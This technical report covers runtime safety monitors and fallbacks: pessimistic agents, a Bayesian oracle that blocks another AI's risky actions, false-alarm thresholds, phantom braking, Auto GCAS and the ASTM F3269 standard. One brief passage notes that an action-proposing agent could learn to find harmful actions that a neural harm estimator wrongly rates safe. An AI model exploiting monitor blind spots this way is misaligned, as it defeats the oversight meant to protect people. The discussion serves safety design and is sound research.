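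They prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes an event that has not happened before unless the mentor does so first. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it. For any event E within the chosen limits on computing time and memory, the class includes a copy of the true model, changed so that all rewards stop forever once E occurs. The copy and the true model make identical predictions until E happens, so data collected before then cannot change their relative weights. As long as the copy is in the set, any policy about to cause E has a worst-case score of zero, so the agent picks another policy or turns to the mentor.

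The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's initial weight. If w is 1 in 1,000 and the designers accept a 1 percent chance of failure, β must be 0.99999. They could improve these odds by letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the weight of the true model.

Despite its caution, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run and almost never needs help. But the proof gives no bound on how long this takes, and updating the weights is intractable unless the class is very simple. The agent also avoids harmless novelties, because it cannot tell them from disasters. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

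### A bound on harm over plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics to check the actions of another AI system. A separate program estimates the chance of harm from a proposed action under each of many theories of the world, and blocks the action if the highest estimate among the plausible theories exceeds a threshold.

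The program ranks theories by their current probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory's initial probability was p and the designers accept a chance δ that the bound on harm fails. If α is below δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm does not exceed the highest estimate from the plausible theories, at any time and for any action.

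For example, suppose four theories start with equal probabilities. After some observations, their probabilities are 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent, and the chances of harm from an action under them are 1, 4, 30 and 90 percent. The weighted average is 6 percent, which might be acceptable. But for δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The least likely theory then still counts as plausible, so the bound on harm is 90 percent. With α = 0.1, only the two most likely theories count and the bound is 4 percent, but the proof no longer applies.

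The approach has no built-in way to detect that all its theories are wrong. Probabilities always add up to one, so a Bayesian set does not become empty even when every theory fits the data badly. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the probability concentrates on the theories that are closest to it overall. Those theories may still be badly wrong about harm. A separate monitor that tests the whole class of theories, like the betting monitor for the robot in the wind, would have to detect the poor fit.

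Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 10 actions. The rewards depend on a hidden list of 10 binary digits, so there are 1,024 possible theories, always including the true one. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent therefore has a reason to take risks, as a company might when profit conflicts with safety.

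Over 10,000 games with a very small α, the program blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a program that used the weighted average. The formal guarantee was of little practical use here because it required a set of models so wide that the agent could do almost nothing.

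The threshold matters as well as the bound. When the researchers allowed a 10 percent chance of harm per action, explosions were frequent even with a program that used the true theory. If each of the 25 actions in a game carried that risk, the chance of an explosion would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 percent.

Limiting this excess caution is one of the open problems that Bengio and colleagues list. Another arises if a neural network estimates the harm, which they expect to be necessary in realistic settings. The agent that proposes actions could learn to find harmful ones that the network wrongly rates as safe.

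## False alarms, phantom braking and where to set the trigger

Designers have to choose a trigger, which sets how strong the evidence against the world model must be before the fallback takes over. A machine that falls back at every doubtful reading is safe but of little use, like the program in Bengio and colleagues' game that prevented explosions by blocking nearly every action. If the machine falls back only once the model is certainly wrong, it may have no time left to act. Any practical trigger will cause some false fallbacks, in which the machine falls back although its model was still good enough.

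### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability, given everything the monitor has observed, that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The choice also depends on three other quantities:

- c is the cost of a false fallback, such as a needless stop.
- L is the average loss from carrying on under a wrong model.
- q is the fraction of that loss that the fallback fails to prevent.

If the machine carries on, its expected loss is pL. If it falls back, it loses c when the model is right and qL when the model is wrong, which gives (1 − p)c + pqL on average. Falling back is better when this is less than pL, or equivalently when

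p > c / (c + (1 − q)L).

Suppose a collision is 50,000 times as bad as a needless stop, but only one wrong model in 50 leads to a collision. Then c = 1 and L = 50,000/50 = 1,000. With a fallback that always works (q = 0), the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. With one that prevents only 10 percent of the loss (q = 0.9), it is 1/101, or about 1 percent. A weak fallback justifies fewer alarms because its needless stops do just as much harm and its justified stops prevent less.

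The value of q depends on what has gone wrong. On the slippery road, emergency braking removes only a third of the example car's kinetic energy before impact. If the loss is proportional to that energy, q is two thirds and the threshold is 0.3 percent. A fallback that prevents nothing has a threshold of 100 percent. Some fallbacks can make matters worse, as the scripted manoeuvre for the robot arm did under some test conditions. Then q is above 1, and using the fallback is not justified even if the system is certain that its model is wrong.

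The formula includes c only when the alarm is false, although a justified stop also disrupts the journey. If c applies in both cases, the threshold becomes c/((1 − q)L). In the two examples this still gives about 0.1 and 1 percent, so the difference matters only when c is very large or the fallback is nearly useless.

### From one ride to a fleet

Estimating p is harder than applying the formula, because p depends on how rare wrong models are as well as on how good the monitor is. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis gives 500,000 rides a week, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 ride in 10,000, or 50 a week. Suppose also that the model is wrong on 1 ride in 100,000, or five a week, and that the monitor detects nearly all of these. Then only about five of the roughly 55 alarms each week are genuine, so p is about 9 percent.

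The cars should still fall back every time under the formula, since 9 percent is far above either threshold. Even with the weak fallback, the five justified fallbacks prevent a loss of about 500, while the 50 false ones cause a loss of 50. When accidents are much worse than needless stops, a well-chosen trigger can produce mostly false alarms, and these are mostly what passengers and other drivers will see.

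A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 rides is also harder to achieve than it sounds. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 12,000 checks in a 20-minute ride. If the checks were independent, each could have at most about a 1 in 120 million chance of raising a false alarm.

Making false alarms rarer usually delays real ones. The betting monitor for the robot in the wind typically needed 67 steps to detect the wind when the chance of a false alarm was limited to 5 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would require the monitor's money to reach 10,000 instead of 20, which would take about 206 steps. The limit would be 500 times lower, but detection would take about three times as long.

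### Phantom braking

Phantom braking occurs when a car slows sharply for an obstacle that is not there. The ordinary driving software usually causes it, rather than a monitor of the software's world model, but the consequences are similar to those of a false fallback, so these cases help to estimate c.

On 16 February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. Complaints had reached 758 by 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla to request data. When NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents (NHTSA's *ODI Resume*, 2026). NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints itself, and most of the other incidents came from Tesla's records.

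In a typical complaint, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds while its adaptive cruise control was on. That is a deceleration of between 1.5 m/s², which is gentle, and nearly 9 m/s², which is emergency braking. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. Investigators identified no crashes and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but they said this did not rule out a safety defect.

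On these figures, c is probably low. If one incident in 8,600 led to a crash, 25,900 incidents would have produced about three, so the true rate is probably lower. Even at that rate, and even if a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the risk of a crash adds only about a tenth to the expected harm of each slowdown. But this estimate applies to cars whose drivers could cancel the braking within seconds, and a driverless taxi has nobody to press the accelerator. Phantom braking can also be more dangerous in other cars. In February 2022 the regulator opened a separate investigation of about 1.7 million Hondas after similar complaints, a few of which alleged collisions with minor injuries. It expanded the investigation to about 3 million cars in 2024.

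The complaints are a poor guide to how often phantom braking happens, because many drivers never report it and publicity encourages others to. NHTSA found that complaints about the Teslas rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and related news stories. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, although owners may also have stopped reporting them.

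### False-activation tests in the US braking rule

A US safety standard issued in May 2024 requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking, and it also limits false braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* includes two tests for false activation, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick, of the kind that covers holes in the road during construction. In the other, it passes between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 m apart.

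Testers run each test with and without the driver's brake applied. The system may brake slightly, but it fails if it raises the peak deceleration 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more above what the driver's braking alone would produce.

A car that passes both tests might still brake for a shadow, because neither test includes the shadows that Tesla drivers described. The test conditions also exclude overhead structures, rain, fog and driving towards a low sun. The tests can catch two specific mistakes, but they cannot measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary roads.

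Other parts of the standard give designers reason to make the car brake earlier. The car must avoid a stationary vehicle from any speed up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. If it brakes at 9 m/s², it has to start 0.6 s before it would reach the obstacle at 40 km/h, and 1.2 s before at 80 km/h. At higher speeds, the system therefore has to decide to brake while the obstacle is further away and the evidence is usually weaker.

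Carmakers have objected to the standard since 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the president of their trade association, who predicted that the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The regulator had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

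On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. NHTSA also asks the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

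The standard also prevents most drivers from turning the system off. Manufacturers may provide an off switch only in special cases, such as police vehicles or a towing mode. This preserves the protection even if drivers find the system annoying, but they also cannot turn off a system that often brakes without cause.

### Auto GCAS: waiting until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, handles false alarms differently. It takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot was unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

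Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn at more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from over 3 miles to below 4,400 feet, and without intervention the student would have died in less than four seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up at 5 g while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover.

The system has three requirements, in this order of priority:

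1. Do no harm. It must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not interfere. The pilot must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without interruption.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing ground collisions is the purpose of Auto GCAS, but it comes last among the system's priorities. The FAA VAIL Project explains that constant needless pull-ups, called nuisance fly-ups, could distract or disorient pilots. Pilots might also switch the system off, and it would then provide no benefit. Auto GCAS therefore does nothing when it cannot establish that the danger is real or that acting would help. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

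This is compatible with the break-even formula, which compares falling back now with never falling back. On that comparison, even slight suspicion would justify a pull-up, because a crash is so much worse than an unnecessary pull-up. But Auto GCAS can also wait. Waiting adds almost no risk until the last moment at which a pull-up still works, and it gives the pilot more time to pull up first. By the time the system acts, a crash is nearly certain without it.

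For example, an aircraft is diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees. A pull-up at 5 g leaves about 4 g to bend its path upwards after gravity, so the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of

200² / (4 × 9.81) = 1,020 m

and loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) = 137 m of height before it is level. It is descending at 100 m/s, so a system that acted one second earlier would interrupt any pilot who planned to pull up from less than 237 m. Engineers sometimes define a nuisance in just these terms. An activation is nuisance-free only if it comes so late that at least one control has to reach its limit to avoid the ground.

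The calculation depends on the world model being correct. The system predicts the flight path from GPS positions and the aircraft's known performance, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. An error in any of these can make the calculated last moment later than the true one. For example, if damage or a heavy load limited the aircraft to 4 g, it would lose 182 m instead of 137 m, and if it began its pull-up at the calculated last moment, it would hit the ground. Auto GCAS protects against pilot failure, so a designer cannot simply copy its timing for an alarm meant to detect errors in the model itself.

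Doing nothing when in doubt is also safer in an F-16 than in a driverless car, because a trained pilot is usually still flying the F-16. The car stays under the control of its advanced controller, whose world model may no longer be accurate.

The results are good, though they mostly concern successful rescues. Shapiro reports that tests up to 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. That is about 16 fly-ups per flight, so the crews must have provoked them deliberately. The tests give strong evidence that the manoeuvre works but little evidence of how often it would interrupt normal flying. The system entered service in late 2014 and had four confirmed saves by mid-2016. At that time, the US Air Force expected it to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16.

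It has already passed that figure. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced on 2 December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel will install it on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more types of aircraft.

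### How false alarms affect people

When the fallback is a person, false alarms may also make that person stop responding to genuine ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. Participants worked on another task while receiving alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of them responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine.

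This is a poor strategy when accidents are severe. Someone who responds to a quarter of the alarms, and cannot tell which are genuine, misses three quarters of the real emergencies. With c = 1 and L = 1,000, a 25 percent chance that the alarm is genuine would justify responding every time. A person who ignores three alarms in four has a q of at least 0.75, so frequent false alarms make the fallback they trigger less reliable.

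False alarms can also do more damage than missed failures. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had participants do a tracking task and watch for system failures with an automatic aid. An aid that often raised false alarms hurt overall performance more than one that often missed failures. It made participants respond less well to alarms and made them less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent.

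However, laboratory results do not always apply to professionals. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues studied 495 collision alerts from US air traffic control centres, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored genuine ones or responded to them more slowly. They often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers can see the traffic on their own displays, while many laboratory participants have little information besides the alarm.

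Pilots also differ in what they can check, and the crew of Air France flight 447 may have dismissed a genuine stall warning as false. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, by Lyons, Ho and colleagues, examined what made test pilots trust Auto GCAS. Their trust depended partly on an algorithm free of nuisance activations, on fly-ups that resembled what a pilot would do, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. This was a case study of test pilots, so it does not show how many nuisance fly-ups an ordinary pilot would tolerate.

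### What it costs to be more certain

Designers can reduce false fallbacks without simply raising the threshold, but most methods use up some of the time the fallback has to act.

The simplest way to filter out false alarms is a confirmation delay, which makes the system wait for several alarming readings in a row before it reacts. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every 0.1 s and 1 reading in 1,000 is a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 1 in a billion, which is better than the 1 in 120 million that the taxi fleet needs. But a shadow or a dirty lens can affect many successive readings. If each false reading has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the chance of three in a row is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1 in 1,200, so the delay achieves almost nothing. Many of the Tesla slowdowns lasted a second or more, and if the false detections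 behind them lasted as long, a delay of a few readings would not have filtered them out.

Waiting for two more readings takes 0.2 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m. With a gap of 50 m, the example car can still stop in time, because without the delay it would stop with 6.7 m to spare. With a gap of 43.3 m, the delay would make it hit the obstacle at 6.9 m/s. If the car always drove at 19.0 m/s instead, it could wait the extra 0.2 s and still stop within 43.3 m.

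Whether a car with no safety margin should wait for more readings depends on p, the probability that the alarm is genuine. At 6.9 m/s the car still has 12 percent of its original kinetic energy, so with L = 1,000 waiting adds a loss of 120 if the alarm is genuine. If the extra readings would expose every false alarm, waiting avoids a loss of 1 when the alarm is false. The car should therefore wait only if p is below 1/121, or about 0.8 percent. For the taxi fleet's alarms p is 9 percent, so a car with no margin should brake at once.

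A graded response makes better use of the waiting time. The car brakes gently at 2 m/s² when suspicion first arises, and brakes fully only if the evidence is still there half a second later. Once the brakes respond, the car covers 9.75 m in that half second and slows to 19 m/s, from which it needs another 30.1 m to stop. The total is 6.5 m more than with full braking from the start, whereas waiting half a second before braking would have added 10 m. If the alarm is false, the car has lost only 1 m/s. To keep the car from alternating between gentle braking and normal driving, designers can require stronger evidence for resuming normal driving than for staying slow.

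The US braking standard also uses a graded response, since the car must normally warn the driver before it brakes. In the tests that include a human response, the driver's brake comes on about one second after the warning. At 100 km/h the car travels 28 m in that second. A false warning does little harm, but a warning has to come early to be useful, and an early warning is more likely to be false.

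A second, independent signal can remove far more false alarms. If two monitors each raise a false alarm on 1 ride in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will do so on 1 ride in 100 million. If cars fall back only when both monitors agree, the fleet would have one false fallback about every four years instead of 50 a week. But if a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that affects both monitors, about five a week remain. Requiring agreement also makes detection worse. If each monitor detects 99 percent of wrong models, again with independent errors, both will detect only 98 percent. The car also has to wait for the slower monitor, and at 20 m/s it travels another 6 m during a 0.3 s wait.

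Tesla's cars offer limited evidence about the value of a second signal. In mid-2021 the company switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data matched this change, and complaints to the regulator began to rise that November. But NHTSA did not conclude that removing the radar caused the phantom braking, and publicity makes the rise in complaints hard to interpret. Radar would also not always be a reliable check, since it can produce false detections, for instance from metal objects that a car could safely drive over.

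## The aviation standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is an aviation standard for combining a monitor, a trigger and a fallback. Its working group included staff of Boeing, the German Aerospace Center and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The standard describes runtime assurance, which extends the Simplex architecture beyond control systems. An unverified function replaces the advanced controller, an assured recovery function replaces the baseline controller, and a monitor and a switch together replace the decision module.

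Regulators normally want evidence that manufacturers developed every safety-relevant component with enough rigour. A manufacturer may be unable to produce this evidence for a neural network, or for a car component whose source code is unavailable. F3269 offers a way to use such a component, provided that assured components around it can detect its misbehaviour and take over.

### What the designer does first

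The designer begins with a safety assessment of how bad a failure of the unverified function would be, which determines how rigorously the other parts must be developed. Civil aviation grades this rigour from level E up to level A, the most demanding. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, state in *ASTM F3269* that the other parts need the level that the unverified function would have needed. If an autopilot performs a level A function, its monitor, switch and recovery function must all reach level A. With a less rigorously developed monitor, the aircraft's safety would depend on a part that had not been checked thoroughly enough.

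The designer then works out where the monitor and the recovery function are effective, sets the limits the aircraft must stay within, and calculates how early the recovery function must start. These decisions become requirements in the aircraft's specification, and engineers verify them in the usual way. The standard provides an architecture and a list of things to determine, but leaves the methods and most of the numbers to the designer.

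### One alarm, component by component

Suppose a neural network steers a delivery drone that must stay inside a permitted area. The network flies the drone straight towards the edge at 20 m/s.

In the standard's terms, the network is the complex function. This can be any hardware or software not developed under accepted aviation practices. It can also be a person, such as the pilot in the standard's example of a ground collision avoidance system like Auto GCAS.

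Position and speed readings go first to the input manager, which decides whether the other assured parts may use them. It checks each reading by itself, for instance by rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees. It also compares independent measurements. For example, if the satellite receiver shows the drone moving 2 m every tenth of a second, the measured speed should be about 20 m/s. The input manager adds an estimate of quality, including accuracy and age, to each reading it passes on.

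The safety monitor compares the drone's position with a trigger threshold some distance inside the edge. When the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function. A designer may install several monitors that use different methods and measurements, but must then add an arbitrator to settle disagreements between them, because the monitor must always select exactly one source of commands. If several recovery functions are available, the monitor needs a rule for ranking them, such as putting the one with the least risky outcome first.

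The switch disconnects the neural network and connects the chosen recovery function. Only the monitor controls the switch, and the changeover must not jolt the aircraft dangerously. The recovery function brakes the drone to a hover. It may use only data that the input manager has approved, and it must have commands ready the moment it is selected. The monitor may later return control to the network if the network's behaviour has become acceptable.

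### The gap between the threshold and the bound

The edge of the permitted area is a predefined bound, a limit the drone must stay within to remain in a safe state. If the drone crosses it, the runtime assurance system has failed. The safety monitor's trigger threshold lies inside the bound, and the gap between them must be wide enough to cover everything that happens from the first measurement to the end of the recovery.

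ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, includes the 2017 edition's breakdown of this time. The durations below are illustrative. They assume that the network accelerates the drone at 2 m/s² until the recovery function takes effect, after which the drone brakes at 4 m/s².

| Stage | Time | Distance |
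|---|---|---|
| Input delay: sensors and input manager | 0.1 s | 2.0 m |
| Decision delay: monitor and switch | 0.1 s | 2.0 m |
| Recovery function delay: until the drone starts to brake | 0.3 s | 6.2 m |
| Recovery: braking from 21 m/s to a hover | 5.25 s | 55.1 m |
| Total | 5.75 s | 65.4 m |

The monitor therefore has to act at least 65.4 m before the edge, plus any safety buffer the risk assessment requires. If the designer had assumed the drone would keep a constant speed during the delays, they would have calculated a gap of 60 m, and the drone would have overshot the edge by 5.4 m.

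A fixed threshold of 65.4 m would waste space when the drone flies slowly, because at 10 m/s it needs only 20.4 m. The standard allows thresholds and bounds that the computer recalculates in flight, but warns that these may be imprecise and may need an extra margin. It also recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth, but gives no figure for either.

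After crossing the threshold, the drone may recover and hand control back to the network. It may also remain safe under the recovery function for the rest of the flight, because the network is still misbehaving or because the drone cannot get back inside the threshold. The standard counts both outcomes as successes.

### Coverage

A recovery function is useless in conditions where no monitor can tell that the aircraft needs it, and a monitor is useless where no recovery function works. The complex function may therefore operate only where the aircraft has both. If R₁ to Rₙ are the sets of operating conditions in which each recovery function demonstrably works, and M₁ to Mₖ are the corresponding sets for the monitors, the system's coverage is

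(R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ) ∩ (M₁ ∪ … ∪ Mₖ).

Suppose the drone's monitor works at any height up to 120 m, an emergency landing works from up to 30 m, and a parachute needs at least 60 m to open. The drone is then covered from the ground to 30 m and from 60 to 120 m, but to climb between these bands it must pass through 30 m of air where neither recovery works. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer must either close such a gap by developing another monitor or recovery function, or forbid the complex function from operating there. For this drone, forbidding it would mean either staying below 30 m or letting an assured controller fly the climb.

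The formula is slightly too permissive if applied mechanically. It counts a condition as covered when any monitor and any recovery function work there, even if that monitor cannot recognise the kind of failure the recovery function is meant for. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the stricter requirement a designer needs to meet, which is that at every operating point a monitor must be able to detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function.

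### What changed between the editions

The 2017 edition dealt with the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft and defined a complex function as software that is hard to predict. The 2021 edition covers any unassured hardware or software and may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It added the coverage calculation, the arbitrator for several monitors and the explicit consistency checks in the input manager. It also lets manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with less reapproval work, since the assured parts around it stay the same.

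The 2021 edition removed some useful guidance from the main text. The 2017 edition defined each delay and included a timing diagram, whereas the 2021 edition requires designers to "quantify and address" timing and gives an example in an appendix. The older edition also suggested that repeated recoveries during one mission may mean the complex function is performing badly. They could equally mean that the aircraft no longer behaves as its designers assumed.

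ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active and included it in the 2026 volume of its annual book of standards.

### An autopilot that learns in flight

One of the appendices gives an example, contributed by Mike Vukas of the FAA, of an autopilot for small aircraft that uses machine learning and keeps adapting while it flies. Conventional certification would be very difficult, because the program that flies the aircraft next month may differ from the one that engineers tested. Runtime assurance avoids this problem by leaving the autopilot uncertified and limiting what it can do. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an assured recovery function takes over. The pilot is a second fallback and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

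A rough calculation shows how the architecture explained in the appendix could work. Suppose the aircraft must not bank more than 60 degrees, and the autopilot could roll it at up to 30 degrees per second. If the system needs 0.3 s to respond, the aircraft rolls another 9 degrees before recovery begins. A recovery function that slows the roll by 60 degrees per second every second needs a further 7.5 degrees to stop it. The system must therefore trigger recovery at a bank angle of no more than 43.5 degrees.

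The pilot could not replace this recovery function in a fast roll. If the pilot took 2 s to notice the problem and take the controls, the aircraft would roll 60 degrees in that time and exceed the limit even from level flight. In a slow drift of 3 degrees per second, it would roll only about 6 degrees. The pilot is therefore a good second fallback against gradual failures, and against faults the monitor was not designed to detect, but only if those faults leave enough time to react.

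As in any Simplex design, nobody has to predict what the autopilot will learn, but the model of the aircraft has to be right.

### When the design model is wrong

A system that follows every step of the standard can still fail as the example car did on the slippery road. Suppose the delivery drone carries a heavier parcel than its designers planned for and can brake at 3 m/s² instead of 4. The monitor, switch and recovery function all work as intended when the drone crosses the threshold 65.4 m from the edge. But the drone needs 83.8 m to stop, so it overshoots the permitted area by about 18 m. The designers used the same braking figure to calculate the coverage, set the threshold and approve the recovery function.

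The input manager might not help either. The standard requires it to check measurements for consistency "using known models of behavior". Some of these models hold whatever the drone weighs, such as speed being the rate at which position changes. But if the input manager also compares the drone's deceleration with what its motors should produce, the predicted value will be 4 m/s² and the measured value 3. It may then reject the correct reading as a sensor fault. The same disagreement could serve as an invalidation alarm, but only if the designer has the monitor treat it as evidence against the model.

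The safety monitor instead looks for misbehaviour by the complex function and for signs that the aircraft is about to leave its safe state. Because it may watch the behaviour of the whole aircraft, it can respond to some effects of a wrong model, such as a gust that blows the drone across the threshold. But the recovery function it then selects may depend on the same model. Recalculating the threshold in flight helps if the designer has included the parcel's weight in the formula. However, the standard specifies that even varying thresholds are "determined during design", so the formula cannot allow for a cause that nobody considered.

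Nagarajan and colleagues address uncertainty in general through margins and coverage. They make the applicant responsible for allowing enough margin, and they require recovery functions to work throughout the range in which the complex function operates. A 20 m buffer would have kept the heavy drone inside its area, but choosing that buffer requires a reasonable estimate of how wrong the model could be. Designers of robust baseline controllers face the same difficulty. The standard excludes operation outside the calculated coverage from its scope. An invalidation alarm may mean that the aircraft is already outside that coverage, or that nobody knows any longer where the coverage ends.

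The architecture allows better fallbacks because it requires the monitor to support switching from one recovery function to another. A designer could therefore add a parachute for cases where braking turns out to be too weak. The experimental aircraft in another appendix has a human safety pilot as a catch-all. Its neural network learns how the real dynamics differ from the design model. After damage, the network might fly the aircraft better than a recovery function designed for the undamaged one, and switching to that function would then make matters worse. A human pilot can at least see how the aircraft is responding and adjust.

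Other engineers have proposed checking for model errors explicitly. In work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the engineering company Barron Associates divided a flight control system into levels and wrote down what each level assumes and guarantees. A runtime monitor was to check these statements, including the guarantee "Dynamic model valid". Nagarajan and colleagues call a later study by the same company seminal, but F3269 does not require a check that the model is valid.

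Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of recommendations from NASA's Ames Research Center, also go further than the standard in several respects. They recommend that:

- conditions that make the main function fail must not disable the monitor or the backup function;
- engineers must verify that the operating conditions assumed for the backup match the real ones;
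- the monitor should, if possible, also check the arguments on which the safety case rests.

The last of these is a reason to have the drone's monitor test the braking figure before the drone gets near the edge. Auto GCAS follows a related principle. It does not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues accept that runtime assurance works well in aviation but doubt that it transfers easily to machine learning. Under current practice, a level A monitor and backup reduce the requirement on the main function only to level C, and there is no agreed method for showing that a neural network meets even that. The monitor also has to detect every failure of the network under all operating conditions. Many monitors for unfamiliar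 inputs are themselves built with machine learning, and unforeseen situations are hard to specify. If the switching logic has to weigh uncertain evidence, it may become as hard to assure as the function it guards.

Fenn and colleagues discuss giving the monitor its own sensors for conditions known to degrade the network, such as poor light for a camera. This reduces the shared dependence, but it covers only known conditions. Brat and Pai conclude from such gaps that runtime assurance should not excuse manufacturers from assuring the complex function as well. Under F3269, designers similarly should not use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design, but they may include functions that have never been through a conventional assurance process.

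### How authorities and test programmes use it

Regulators have supported research on runtime assurance for years. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), funded jointly by NASA and the FAA, applied it to the automatic landing function of a hypothetical electric aircraft. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) used the 2017 edition of F3269 to enclose a machine-learning component. The standard's stated aim was for the FAA to eventually accept monitors built to it as sufficient.

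The FAA does not appear to have formally accepted F3269 as a way of meeting its rules. It accepted another ASTM standard, F3264-24, a specification for certifying small aeroplanes, on 20 May 2025 in FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), but there seems to be no comparable notice for F3269. No draft was pending in late September 2026 either, when FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no documents. A manufacturer can still propose F3269 to the authority for a particular aircraft, and those discussions are often not public.

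Two research reports suggest that US authorities do not regard runtime assurance as a complete answer for AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed it among other techniques and recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which the FAA sponsored but does not treat as policy, concentrates on arguments for the AI component itself. Its hypothetical system uses cameras to keep a landing aircraft on the runway's centreline. The manufacturer would have to argue that the system's specification captures what people need, that the system meets the specification, and that it has no unacceptable side effects. The FAA and NASA are considering this approach as a basis for approving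 software that existing standards do not fit.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published further draft guidance in June 2026. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that regulators should ask how an operator will detect degraded performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after an AI system enters service. It also warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", which applies to any design that names the pilot as a recovery function. EASA did not mention F3269 when describing these plans. According to a summary by 120magl, the November proposal excludes systems that learn during operation and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If so, the proposal would not cover the learning autopilot in F3269's appendix.

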